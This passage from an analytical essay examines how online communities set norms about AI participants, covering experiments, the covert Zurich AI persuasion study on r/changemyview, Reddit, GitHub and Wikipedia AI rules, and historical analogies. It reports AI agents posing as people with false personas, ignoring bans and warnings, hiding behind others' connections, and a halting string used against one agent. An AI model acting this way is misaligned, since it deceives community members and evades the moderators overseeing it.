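A few agents seemed to help a group agree, but agents hindered agreement when they made up a third or half of the group. When they made up three quarters, the group agreed again, but on the agents' terms. The group with three agents settled on descriptions like "a sitting rabbit". The group with 18 listed triangles and squares, and its human members were less satisfied with the result. Someone who looked only at the strength of agreement would have thought the two groups were much alike.

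Judging by the number of participants, the researchers ran just one group at each share, so some of the pattern may come from differences between particular groups. The choice of model also mattered. When Chen and colleagues repeated the one-third condition with a weaker model, final similarity was 0.73 instead of 0.53.

In another group with one third AI agents, the researchers told the agents to stick to their own wording. That group ended up 9.6% less alike than the ordinary one-third group. Stubborn minorities of that size won over almost everyone in Centola's experiment, but the comparison is loose because those players all pushed the same name, while these agents could each stick to a different sentence.

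After the game, people reviewed some of their exchanges and guessed which partners had been AI. In groups where agents made up half or less, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. This resistance protects a group only if members can recognise AI, and Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* that they often can't. In their game, pairs of players described shapes to each other without being told whether their partner was human. Only 12% mistook GPT-5 for a person when it had ordinary instructions. When the researchers told it to write more like a person, 59% made that mistake, which is no better than guessing. People correctly identified human partners 84% of the time.

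All of these games reward matching. Nobody had a reason to object to calling a shape a rabbit, so the results don't show how AI participants affect what a group approves of.

### The r/changemyview experiment

The best-documented case of covert AI participation in a real community was on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and give an award to any comment that changes their mind. The forum forbids undisclosed AI-generated content. The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments under 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Decoder puts the total at 1,783 comments. The accounts claimed to be people such as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

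Community Signal's *University of Zurich researchers conducted an AI persuasion experiment* recounts that the researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, while preparing to publish. The moderators told members in late April, in an announcement that the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. They called the forum "a decidedly human space" and said they would have refused permission and had asked the university to apologise and advise against publication. The university's ethics commission replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher and would in future consult communities before such experiments. But it considered the risks minimal and thought that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

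Reddit then banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The university told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that its ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university also said that the lead researcher had left before the study began.

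The draft states that members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, but some may have suspected it and thought they weren't allowed to say so. The moderators had to reassure members that the forum's Rule 3 did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts under the announcement. Reddit had removed some of the accounts before the announcement, which listed 13 that were still active. Its chief legal officer said the company had detected "many" of them, according to Deccan Herald's *University of Zurich scientists made Reddit users AI test subjects*. Reddit may therefore have missed some, and a small forum has far less data to work with.

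The draft also reported that the comments were unusually persuasive. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticizes the researchers for not controlling for other bots, trolls or deleted posts. The more useful result for moderators is that AI accounts could take part for months in a forum that banned them. The accounts argued with individual members rather than posing as a crowd that agreed, so the case doesn't show how well manufactured consensus works.

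Disclosing the experiment also did harm. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some bot operators may even welcome exposure, because it spreads the same doubt.

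### More machines at the door

In 2026, people running small servers began to report a different problem, the number of AI accounts trying to join. Szell (2026), who helps run the Mastodon server datasci.social, wrote on 30 August that attempted sign-ups had risen by more than 1,000% within weeks and that AI bots were responsible. The server added a rule allowing only human users, though Szell expected the bots to ignore it. The post gives no absolute numbers, and on a small server a 1,000% rise could be from three attempts a day to 33. The figure counts only the attempts that somebody noticed.

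### Checks and what they cost

A written rule, or a law requiring bots to identify themselves, helps with operators willing to obey it. For the others, a community needs ways to limit how much influence any one operator can have.

The simplest check is to count only votes from accounts that had existed for some time, and had posted, before anyone proposed the poll. This excludes accounts created for the poll, but not ones that an operator set up long before or took over from their owners. Some of the r/changemyview accounts would have passed this check with a three-month minimum.

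This check also excludes newcomers who are real people. Suppose 150 of the forum's 1,000 members joined in the past six months, and 120 of them would accept the AI accounts, as would 480 of the other 850. Excluding the new members would lower support from 60% to 56%, and in a closer vote it could reverse the result. Publishing separate totals for established and new accounts is fairer than discarding votes, and lets everyone see whether the new accounts vote very differently. New accounts can still use posts to shape what members believe about each other.

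Proof of personhood lets someone show that they are a real person, ideally without revealing which one. For a poll, the system must also stop anyone from registering twice. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of who is behind an account one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but they list serious drawbacks. Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks put privacy at risk, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Requiring real identities could also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously, repeating the verification from time to time, and charging a symbolic fee. A one-dollar fee would deter someone who needs a hundred thousand accounts, but the 40 accounts in our forum would cost only $40.

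Verification can also change who votes. Suppose 200 members decline to verify themselves because they value their anonymity, and 140 of these are among the 400 who object to AI accounts. Of the remaining 800 members, 540 would accept the accounts, or 67.5%. If everyone voted, verification would move the result by 7.5 points to prevent a distortion of 1.5 points. Verification makes more sense where turnout is low or an operator could add thousands of accounts. It also doesn't show who wrote a post, since a verified person can paste in a chatbot's text. Small forums may find it too much work, and computer etiquette advises moderators to say openly that they cannot sustain any process for checking that members are human.

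For most communities, I would expect a random sample of known members to be the best value.

The moderator draws names from a list of members who were active before the question arose and asks them privately. An operator gains little by adding accounts, because each has only a small chance of being picked. Even if all 40 accounts got onto the list, they would make up about 4% of the sample and raise the expected result from 60% to 61.5%. The same accounts moved the open poll by seven points.

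Open polls attract the keenest members, so their results can differ from the sample's even if nobody cheated. Turnout is a better clue. If the moderator also asks the sampled members whether they voted in the open poll, and 30% say they did, a forum of 1,000 should have produced about 300 votes, and a total of 600 would need explaining. With 150 people in the sample, the estimate could be off by about 70 votes either way, so this test would expose hundreds of extra votes but not 40. It takes some of the moderator's time and a week or two of waiting, and it again leaves out newcomers.

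One check for coordinated timing is whether accounts registered, posted or voted together more often than independent people would. Forty new accounts that vote within the same hour deserve a closer look. But a newsletter or a link from another site can produce the same pattern, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell coordinated AI accounts from a genuine burst of public feeling. They also expect operators to adapt to whatever the detectors look for.

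Even a low error rate matters, because most accounts are genuine. Suppose a timing check flags 90% of the accounts under common control and 2% of real members. In the forum, it would flag 36 of the 40 extra accounts and 20 of the 1,000 members, so more than a third of the flagged accounts would belong to real people. In a month without a campaign, every flagged account would belong to a real person. The check also requires moderators to keep and study records of each member's activity times, which some members will dislike. And once accusations of being a bot are common, people can use them to discredit opponents.

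A flag is therefore a good reason to question a member, or to set their vote aside until they reply, but a poor reason to ban them. Computer etiquette recommends admitting in advance that moderators will make mistakes, and letting the person behind a wrongly deleted account get in touch. Appeals also take up moderators' time, and an AI agent can file one, as the volunteers at Toot Wales discovered in September.

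## What the rules written by online communities show

The easiest way to see what online communities have decided about AI is to read their written rules, which are public and often carry a date. Researchers can compare thousands of them without surveying anyone.

A rule shows that someone with the authority to write it thought a matter needed settling, and sometimes why. It doesn't show how many members agree with it or follow it. If the moderators of the invented forum banned AI accounts, the ban would look the same from outside whether 60% of members privately accepted the accounts or 10% did. A rule also influences the norm, because newcomers who read it learn what the community supposedly disapproves of, even if nobody enforces it.

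The absence of a rule is harder to interpret. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2025) argues that communities tend to write AI rules after an incident has exposed a disagreement among members. A community without a rule may therefore be a close-knit group where everyone would be appalled by a chatbot's post, or a group where nobody would mind.

### Reddit's first AI rules

Lloyd and colleagues collected the rules of Reddit's publicly listed communities in July 2023 and again in November 2024. They refined a language model's instructions until its answers closely matched their own, then used it to pick out rules about AI. The table covers the 227,737 English-language communities that were present both times.

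| | July 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All communities with an AI rule | 1,348 (0.6%) | 2,808 (1.2%) |
| Largest 1% of communities with an AI rule | 192 (8.4%) | 390 (17.1%) |

The number of communities with an AI rule doubled in 16 months but remained small, partly because fewer than a third of the communities had any written rules. Among those that did, about 4% had a rule on AI in November 2024. Large communities may depend more on written rules because they probably have more incidents and their members know each other less well.

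These figures are two years old and predate the AI agents that troubled Wikipedia and small Mastodon servers in 2026, so they show how rules began rather than how common they are today. Lloyd and colleagues published their data, so anyone who repeats the count could compare the results directly.

AI rules were much more common in communities on some subjects than on others. Lloyd and colleagues report how common each subject is among communities with and without AI rules, so we can estimate, for each subject, how likely a community with any rules was to have one about AI.

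| Subject of the community | Share with an AI rule, November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Art | 20% |
| Celebrities | 17% |
| Entertainment | 5% |
| Games | 3% |
| Hobbies | 3% |
| Humour | 1.5% |
| Support | 1% |
| Politics | 1% |
| All communities with written rules | 4% |

Of the AI rules, 55% were outright bans, 24% were bans with exceptions, and 18% required disclosure, though a rule could fall into more than one group. About 57% concerned images or art, and only 7% mentioned text.

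Moderators gave mostly practical reasons for their rules. They cited low quality in 13% of the rules, inauthenticity in 12% and low effort in 11%. They raised ethical objections in 3%, and objected that AI content isn't human in under 1%. For at least two rules in five, they gave no reason. "Inauthentic" usually meant a fake picture. Moderators of celebrity communities cited inauthenticity in nearly half of their AI rules, and often banned AI images alongside Photoshopped ones. These communities were extending an old norm against doctored photographs to AI images.

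### Open-source software projects

Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to, have written rather different rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined the 2,000 most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, plus 36 well-known projects and organisations. They found 281 AI policies and classified them by hand.

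| What the policy covers | Policies that address it | Encourage AI | Permit AI | Forbid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 276 | 20 | 214 | 42 |
| Comments and discussion | 119 | 2 | 39 | 78 |
| Bug reports, other issues and security | 88 | 3 | 44 | 41 |

Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9% forbid it. Only 15 forbid AI in every kind of contribution, including those of the programming language Zig and the video downloader yt-dlp.

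Hora and colleagues contrast this with a widespread impression that open source is turning against AI, which they attribute to a few public disputes, such as those around the compiler projects LLVM and Rust. A project that closes to outside contributors, as Flue and tldraw did, is also more newsworthy than one that adds a paragraph to its contributor guide. A maintainer who relies on the news could therefore misjudge other maintainers, much as the Vassar students misjudged their peers by listening to the most conspicuous ones. Nobody has surveyed maintainers about whether this happens.

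The 83.3% is a share of policies, not of projects. Hora and colleagues found policies in only 245 of the 2,000 popular projects, or about 12%. Maintainers of the rest may welcome AI, dislike it or not have had to consider it.

Maintainers who permit AI can still be strict about its use. Two-thirds of the policies (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding, testing and being able to explain the code, and 43.4% hold the human contributor responsible for it. Many also describe what happens to "AI slop", meaning careless, mass-produced AI content. Hora and colleagues found ten countermeasures, which appeared 188 times in total.

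| Countermeasure | Times found |
|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 |
| Ban or block the user | 39 |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 |
| Add instructions addressed to AI agents | 4 |
| Label suspect pull requests | 4 |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 |
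| Denounce the user publicly | 3 |

The terminal program Ghostty keeps a public list of people who have submitted AI slop, which other projects may consult. Vitest, a testing tool, labels pull requests that seem fully automated and closes them after three days unless a person responds. The policy of llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, includes an instruction for unsupervised agents to stop and remove the project from their list of targets, but this works only if they read and obey it.

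Hora and colleagues conclude that projects largely forbid autonomous agents, but only 26 of the 188 countermeasures are explicit bans. Their conclusion depends mostly on the requirement for human involvement, which an unsupervised agent cannot meet.

### Disclosure without a convention

Of the policies, 48.8% require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 4.6% say they needn't. The rest give no guidance. Most policies that specify where to disclose AI use ask for it in the pull request description (68 cases) or the commit message (28 cases). Some ask for the name of the AI tool, and others ask how the contributor used it.

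Some projects' rules for crediting AI conflict. The RustPython project asks for an "Assisted-by" tag and rejects the "Co-authored-by" tag that many coding agents add automatically, while Apache Kafka accepts either. The maintainers of Requests, a widely used Python library, tell contributors to remove any tag that credits an AI as co-author. The Linux kernel project recently stopped requiring the model's name, to avoid advertising for the companies that sell the models.

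These projects have rules about disclosure but no shared convention, so a contributor who follows one project's practice in another can break the second project's rules. Everyone would benefit from using the same tag, but each project has so far chosen its own, and few contributors can influence that choice.

### How quickly the software rules are changing

Hora and colleagues also traced the history of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, which they found among the 10,000 most popular projects. Projects created eight of these files in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and had revised about half of the 92 at least once by the time of the study in September.

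The jump from eight to 84 exaggerates how new the rules are. Some projects already had AI rules in a general contributor guide and later moved them into a separate file, as at least one of the recorded changes shows. The study also could not count files that projects created and then deleted.

Only 31 of the 196 recorded changes came with a clear explanation. The most common purposes were to control quality (8), clarify disclosure (7) and make people accountable (5). Three restricted AI use further. At least one project, NetBox, loosened its rules by replacing a ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for coding agents.

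It is unclear whether policies that allow AI are becoming more common. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, found that 78% allowed AI and 22% discouraged it. Hora and colleagues take the rise to 83.3% as a sign that projects are not becoming more restrictive. But the categories changed between the studies. The earlier one classed 51% of policies as welcoming AI, while the later one classed 7.1% as encouraging it, a drop too large for growing hostility to explain. The earlier study also grouped outright bans with milder discouragement, while the later one had a category only for bans. To measure a trend, researchers would have to classify the same projects' policies at two dates using the same categories.

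### The votes on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors make their own rules about AI. In a vote that ended on 15 February 2026, editors of the German-language edition supported a ban by 208 to 108. According to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, the rule prohibits text that a language model has written or edited, on discussion pages as well as in articles. It also bans tools that make edits without a person reviewing each one. Editors may still use AI to correct spelling and grammar, to do research if they check the results themselves, and to translate articles from other editions if they check the translation fully.

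Opponents argued that nobody could reliably detect violations, and some said that such a far-reaching decision needed a two-thirds majority. That would have required 211 of the 316 votes cast, and the ban received 208. Some supporters thought that including discussion pages went too far, but they could only vote for or against the whole package, so the 208 votes overstate support for some parts of it.

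The English edition had moved in smaller steps. In 2023 its editors considered a general ban too harsh. By the end of 2025 they had prohibited AI-generated images and AI-written comments on discussion pages, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. On 24 November 2025 they adopted a guideline, quoted in Willison (2025), against using language models to generate new articles "from scratch", but it did not address AI-written additions to existing articles. In March 2026 they voted 44 to 2 for the broader ban on generating or rewriting article content.

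Earlier proposals on English Wikipedia had failed. An administrator quoted in Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026) said that editors agreed on the need for change but found the drafts either too vague or too rigid. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 editors want no rule, 35 would accept only a strict one, 35 would accept only a flexible one, and 10 would accept either. A strict proposal and a flexible one would each lose by 45 to 55. A third draft that satisfied both camps would win by 80 to 20 without anyone changing their mind about AI. A failed proposal is therefore poor evidence that a community accepts AI, and a sudden landslide does not necessarily mean that opinion has tipped.

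The English vote was lopsided, but only 46 editors took part. Both votes were open polls, so the people who chose to vote may not represent all editors. Dissenters may have stayed away from the English discussion once the result looked obvious. Support was lower in Germany, but editors there were voting on a wider ban, so the difference doesn't show that they like AI more.

### What part the suspected agent played

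The debate behind the English ban began before TomWikiAssist arrived in early March, so the agent's arrival two weeks before the ban doesn't fully explain it. In mid-February editors had begun a discussion of how to protect the site from AI agents, which attracted more than 140 comments, according to The Wikipedian. They were also struggling with AI text from human contributors. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about language models were overwhelming editors.

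Editors had already blocked the agent under the old rules, so they did not need the new one to stop it. Gizmodo reports that the agent acknowledged on its blog that the block followed Wikipedia's policies.

The episode showed how an agent could resist volunteers. One editor posted a string of characters that makes Claude-based systems stop responding, and the agent went silent. Another editor tried the same string about a week later, but it no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the code. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which hid behind other people's home internet connections and ignored warnings. The new rule passed the next day.

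Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, gave both problems as reasons. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports Lebleu's worry that an agent can cause disruption around the clock, on a scale no human editor could match. The agent probably made an existing danger vivid and urgent, but no record shows how many of the 44 would have voted differently without it.

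The ban has lasted. In May, the Ukrainian edition adopted a similar guideline, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). In September, the English edition began warning anyone who pastes text containing traces of a chatbot's formatting data. Lebleu was still defending the ban when IBTimes UK covered it in October.

### Can checking explain the pattern?

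One explanation for these differences is that communities accept AI conditionally where somebody can check the result, and refuse it where they value human authorship itself. The software policies support this. Of those that address code, 15% forbid AI in it, compared with 66% of those that address comments and discussion. The same maintainers often wrote both parts, so the difference can't come only from some projects disliking AI more than others. Reviewers can test code, but a comment is valuable partly because it shows that a person understands the change. Several projects require that people hold all conversations.

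Rules on bug reports suggest that the effort of checking matters too. Maintainers can check a report by trying to reproduce the fault, yet 41 of the 88 policies that cover bug reports forbid using AI for them. Someone can generate a plausible false report in seconds, but a maintainer may need hours to disprove it.

Encyclopedia articles are also checkable, because editors can compare each claim with its source. That was not enough for Wikipedia to allow AI text, even when a person had verified it. Its new policy refuses such text because language models often break the site's content rules, which is a complaint about quality. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, gave a similar reason in June. He said that newer models invent fewer facts but that the problem remained "very, very bad".

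Other editors object on principle. One told Adair that it was important to Wikipedians that people write their content. Both objections support the same rule for now, but they could lead to different rules once models become reliable enough to satisfy Wales, because only the editors who care about quality would then have grounds to relax the ban.

Not all art communities refuse AI. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studied about 122,000 conversations mentioning AI in 80 creative communities on Reddit between April 2022 and February 2025. Members mostly discussed how to use the tools. The sample includes forums devoted to AI art and leaves out those that hardly mentioned AI, so it favours communities interested in AI. Still, the study suggests that people with different norms sort themselves into different communities. About 1% of the AI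 rules in the Reddit census required posts to be AI-generated.

Support communities for people in distress were among the least likely to have AI rules. They are the hardest case for the explanation because human authorship ought to matter most where members come to hear from others who have been through the same thing.

Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, studied five Reddit communities for people recovering from opioid use. They had GPT-4 write replies to members' posts and a second model judge the replies against the communities' norms. About 85% avoided overloading the person with information, and 60% offered reassurance, but 35% gave the kind of directive advice that the norms discourage. A newer model might do better, but it would still have no lived experience to share, as the norms call for, and imitating it could do harm. Yet the only AI rule that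 Mittal and colleagues mention in these communities encourages members to disclose AI use and doesn't ban it.

Lloyd and colleagues suggest that members of support communities may agree so closely about AI that nobody has needed to write a rule. That is plausible, but there would also be no rule if nobody had noticed any AI replies. Overall, the effort of checking explains more of the written rules than authorship does. Authorship may matter just as much, but mainly through unwritten norms, which a count of rules misses.

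### Copying or reacting to the same thing

The number of AI rules has grown quickly on Reddit, on GitHub and across Wikipedia's language editions. This could be a cascade, in which each community that adopts a rule prompts others to follow, but communities could also be reacting separately to a shared shock, such as the release of a new tool.

Communities seem to have been reacting partly to the same events. Most of the dedicated policy files appeared while coding agents were spreading quickly, and several mention OpenClaw, the agent software that ran TomWikiAssist. Liu and colleagues found that discussions of ethics in creative communities surged only around high-profile events. Communities may also be responding to the companies that host them. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found that just over two-thirds of 40 popular social media platforms had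 published some position on AI-generated content by spring 2025.

Some communities also seem to copy each other's rules. Hora, Robbes and their colleagues quote policies from Ghostty and RustPython that both contain the sentence "All AI usage in any form must be disclosed", followed by almost the same instructions. The policies of uv and rust-analyzer, two programming tools, share a sentence that begins "Due to the foundational nature of our projects". The Ukrainian Wikipedia's two main exceptions, for correcting one's own writing and for translation, match those in the English edition. Shared sentences show that communities read each other's rules, but not that they would otherwise have had none. A project may decide to write a rule for its own reasons and borrow the wording to save time.

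The speed of growth can't show whether communities are copying each other's rules or responding to a steadily growing amount of AI text, because either can produce an accelerating curve. It would help to know how much AI text each community was receiving before it wrote a rule, and whether communities linked to it, for example by shared moderators, already had one. The invented figures below show the share of communities that would adopt a rule in the next six months under each explanation.

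| Community's situation | Only the amount of AI text matters | Only copying matters |
|---|---|---|
| Little AI text, no linked community has a rule | 5% | 5% |
| Little AI text, a linked community has a rule | 5% | 25% |
| A lot of AI text, no linked community has a rule | 25% | 5% |
| A lot of AI text, a linked community has a rule | 25% | 25% |

The two middle rows distinguish the explanations. Real figures would probably fall between the columns, and links between communities could be misleading. If a moderator who dislikes AI runs two communities and bans it in both, this would look like copying even though one person made both decisions. Researchers would need exact dates of adoption. The histories of GitHub policy files provide these, but two snapshots of Reddit taken 16 months apart do not.

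An experiment would give a clearer answer. A platform could randomly choose some communities without AI rules, show their moderators what similar communities have written, and leave the rest alone. Because the choice is random, the two groups should receive similar amounts of AI text. If the moderators who saw the examples wrote more AI rules than the others over the following months, the difference would measure how much other communities' rules influence them.

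## What earlier norm changes show

Most communities wrote their rules on AI within the past two years, so nobody can yet say which will last. Older disputes over machines and changes in public habits have had time to settle.

### HagermanBot and the opt-out

In 2006, a Wikipedia guideline asked people to sign their comments on discussion pages, but the software did not require it. A few volunteers added missing signatures by hand, sometimes weeks later. *The Lives of Bots* (Geiger, 2011) recounts how an editor called Hagerman then wrote a bot to do this for everyone. One member of the Bot Approvals Group, the committee of editors that vets bots, approved it in about a day, and nobody else joined the discussion. HagermanBot started on 3 December and signed 790 comments that day.

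Some editors were embarrassed that the bot corrected them before they could sign for themselves. Others didn't want software altering their comments at all. An editor called Sensemaker, who signed by typing a name and no date, asked to be left out. Hagerman agreed within ten minutes, then reversed the decision when another editor argued that discussions need timestamps. Sensemaker appealed to the approvals group. The bot's supporters pointed to the guideline, and its critics replied that nobody had agreed to have the guideline enforced instantly on every comment.

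On 6 December another editor, Rich Farmbrough, argued that Hagerman was right about the guideline but should let people opt out anyway, because editors would turn against bots unless bots behaved better than people. Hagerman agreed the next day. Farmbrough soon created a general opt-out tag for keeping bots off a page, and programmers reduced the code for obeying it to four lines. Approvers came to expect bots to respect the tag unless their operators could explain why not, and refused newsletter bots that had no opt-out.

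The four-day dispute changed the norm about how bots should treat people who object, but barely changed the norm about signatures. The change could happen so quickly partly because Wikipedia already had a system for overseeing bots. Geiger and Halfaker's *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) dates the approvals group to 2004. The group approves each bot for one well-defined task, operators must answer complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that strays from its task.

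The comparison with AI participants is strongest on scale. Signing a stranger's comment was acceptable as an occasional favour but offensive when the bot did it for everyone. Similarly, forum members who tolerate a few chatbot-assisted answers may object to an agent that answers every question within seconds. The bot also exposed a disagreement that had gone unnoticed because editors who disliked the guideline could quietly ignore it.

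But the opt-out worked because the bot annoyed particular people, who could exclude themselves. Nobody can opt out of an encyclopedia with articles written by a language model. The tag also doesn't work if a bot's programmer ignores it. Hagerman, the signature bot's programmer, answered complaints within minutes, whereas The Wikipedian had not heard back from TomWikiAssist's suspected operator when it published its account. And approval for one well-defined task suits a program that adds signatures far better than an agent that can write articles, argue and file complaints.

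### Computers in chess tournaments

In 1967 a program called MacHack VI, written by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt, won a prize for lower-rated players at a local chess tournament. ChessBase quotes Greenblatt recalling that it entered about half a dozen human tournaments and earned a US rating of 1523. That is roughly the level of a club player, and at that strength the program was a curiosity.

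*Chess and Computers*, by the chess historian Edward Winter, reprints a 1989 letter from Ludwig Steinkohl, a German reader. Steinkohl wrote that some players in German, Austrian and Swiss tournaments were refusing to face computers because such games did nothing for their Elo rating, which measures a player's strength. He asked whether computers should have ratings too, or play only in their own events.

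American chess organisers found compromises first. In *No Computers Allowed (TLA)*, a discussion on the US federation's forum, a director who admitted programs in the early 1990s recalls that they couldn't win prizes and that players could ask not to be paired with one. Some organisers announced in advance that computers were not allowed. Developers seem to have stopped entering their programs around 1992. The international federation, FIDE, also restricted prizes. Its *Playing Rules for Computers* include a clause from its 1993 General Assembly that lets computers in human tournaments win only special computer prizes, if there are any.

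Separate events for the machines existed before the refusals. In Communications of the ACM, Monroe Newborn recalls that the Association for Computing Machinery began annual computer tournaments in 1970 and ran them for a quarter of a century. Programmers went there to test their work against other programs. The refusals probably helped to make such events the only place where programs played, but this happened through separate small decisions by players, organisers and developers over about 25 years, not through a vote or crisis. Much of this history rests on undated recollections, so the order of the steps is less certain than the result.

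The comparison with chess holds where members compete for something. Many chess players objected to spending an afternoon on a game that could earn them nothing, however well or badly the machine played. A forum with reputation points could adopt the chess compromise by letting labelled AI accounts answer questions without earning points, so that they never push people down the rankings.

The comparison with chess fails for covert AI accounts because chess programs were visible. A program came with a human operator who sat at the board and moved the pieces, and FIDE's rules specified what that person could decide. Separating programs from human players also suited the developers, who could get what they wanted at computer events. Someone running covert accounts wants a human audience and has no reason to move to a forum for bots.

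In chess, stopping human players from getting help has proved harder than excluding machine players. In the same list of rule changes, US Chess deleted its chapter on computer participants and added new wording on how to adjust the scores of people whose opponents were expelled for receiving assistance.

### Smoking indoors

Smoking bans are the usual example of a law that changed a norm. The best evidence comes from surveys that began before the law took effect. Fong, Craig and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law*, surveyed about 1,500 smokers and 500 non-smokers before France banned smoking in bars and restaurants in January 2008, then twice afterwards.

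| | Winter 2006–07 | Late 2008 | Late 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers who support the ban in bars | 29% | 61% | 77% |
| Non-smokers who support the ban in bars | 62% | 82% | 88% |
| Smokers who support the ban in restaurants | 53% | 77% | 88% |
| Non-smokers who support the ban in restaurants | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Smokers who never allow smoking at home | 23% | 27% | 37% |

France's ban on smoking in restaurants and bars changed behaviour almost at once. Before the law, 97% of smokers had seen people smoking inside on their last visit to a bar, and by late 2008 only 4% had. Smokers' opinions also changed a lot after the law, which suggests that the ban changed them. But if about 30% of French adults smoked, the opinion figures imply that roughly 71% of all adults already supported the restaurant ban before it began, so that ban followed public opinion, while the public was about evenly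 split on the bar ban, with 52% in favour.

Other countries show the same mixture. Ireland banned smoking in all indoor workplaces in March 2004, and support among smokers for a total ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46% within about a year, according to *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support*. But three-quarters of the bar workers in *Before and after study of bar workers' perceptions* had agreed beforehand that the ban was needed to protect their health. The ban also followed a decade in which voluntary and partial restrictions had failed (Schmidt 2007, *A Change in the Air*). In New Zealand, support for smoke-free bars nearly doubled between 2001 and 2005, but only the last 13 points of the rise, from 56% to 69%, came as the law took effect (*One year of smokefree bars and restaurants in New Zealand*).

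The political scientist Julianna Pacheco has found that public opinion and smoking bans influence each other in the United States. According to the University of Michigan's *Public opinion lights the fire for politicians to adopt anti-smoking bans* (2012), people living near a state with a ban were more likely to want one, and their own politicians eventually responded. In *Attitudinal Policy Feedback and Public Opinion*, Pacheco found that people viewed smokers more negatively after a ban, and that those who had lived under one for longer were more willing to support further restrictions.

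Nyborg and Rege (2003), in *On Social Norms*, offer a model of why a rule for one place could change conduct in another. In the model, a considerate smoker accepts the inconvenience of stepping outside in return for other people's approval, and non-smokers disapprove of smoke more strongly the less they are used to it. In an invented example, disapproval is six times the share of time that non-smokers spend in clean air, and the inconvenience of stepping outside is 3.

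| Situation | Time in clean air | Disapproval | At a private party, smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 25% | 1.5 | Light up |
| Workplaces become smoke-free | 60% | 3.6 | Step outside |
| Non-smokers get used to that | 90% | 5.4 | Step outside |
| The government repeals the rule | 90% | 5.4 | Step outside |

The last row shows the prediction that once expectations have shifted, the norm will persist even if the rule is repealed. Nyborg and Rege derived it in *The evolution of considerate smoking behavior*, an earlier version of their paper. They found evidence of such a shift in Norway after the country tightened its smoking law in 1988, but the prediction about repeal comes from the model alone.

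According to the University of Exeter's summary of a later article by Nyborg and others, anti-smoking laws helped to change norms almost overnight, even in private homes. The French figures show a change in the same direction, but a slower one. Few smokers changed their rules at home in the first year, and the larger rise came by 2012. With no comparison country, some of the change may have happened without the law. Support for a ban in outdoor eating areas stayed at about a third. *Public support for smoke-free policies in outdoor areas and (semi-)private places*, a review, found 12 before-and-after studies. Support rose significantly in six and did not change significantly in the other six, so a rule doesn't reliably change opinion.

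Pluralistic ignorance may partly explain the Irish case. Crooked Timber's *Smoking bans and public norms* (2009) suggests that the old norm in pubs was much weaker than it looked, and that the law gave non-smokers the confidence to object. The author admits to having only anecdotes.

Habituation is the useful part of the comparison for AI. If members rarely see AI-written answers because the main board excludes them, they may be more annoyed by one in a side channel. Members who read AI text all day may stop minding it, so a community that waits too long to make a rule could lose support for one. Nobody has tested whether disapproval of AI text depends on exposure in this way.

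A smoker at a party, however, knows that everyone can smell the cigarette, while someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer may go unnoticed and never face disapproval. The case against second-hand smoke also rested on medical evidence of harm to bystanders, whereas many objections to AI participants concern trust or human company, on which members can reasonably differ.

### What spelling changes look like from above

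Surveys catch a norm at two or three moments. Spelling leaves a record for every year. Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, followed 2,541 changes in English and Spanish through books published between 1800 and 2008. They sorted the changes by what lay behind them:

- In 23 cases the Royal Spanish Academy, the official authority on the language, changed a spelling, such as *quando* to *cuando*.
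- In 900 cases American dictionaries promoted a spelling such as *center* over *centre*, without power to impose it.
- In the rest no authority took a side. Most of these were Spanish verbs whose past subjunctive has two equivalent endings, *-ra* and *-se*.

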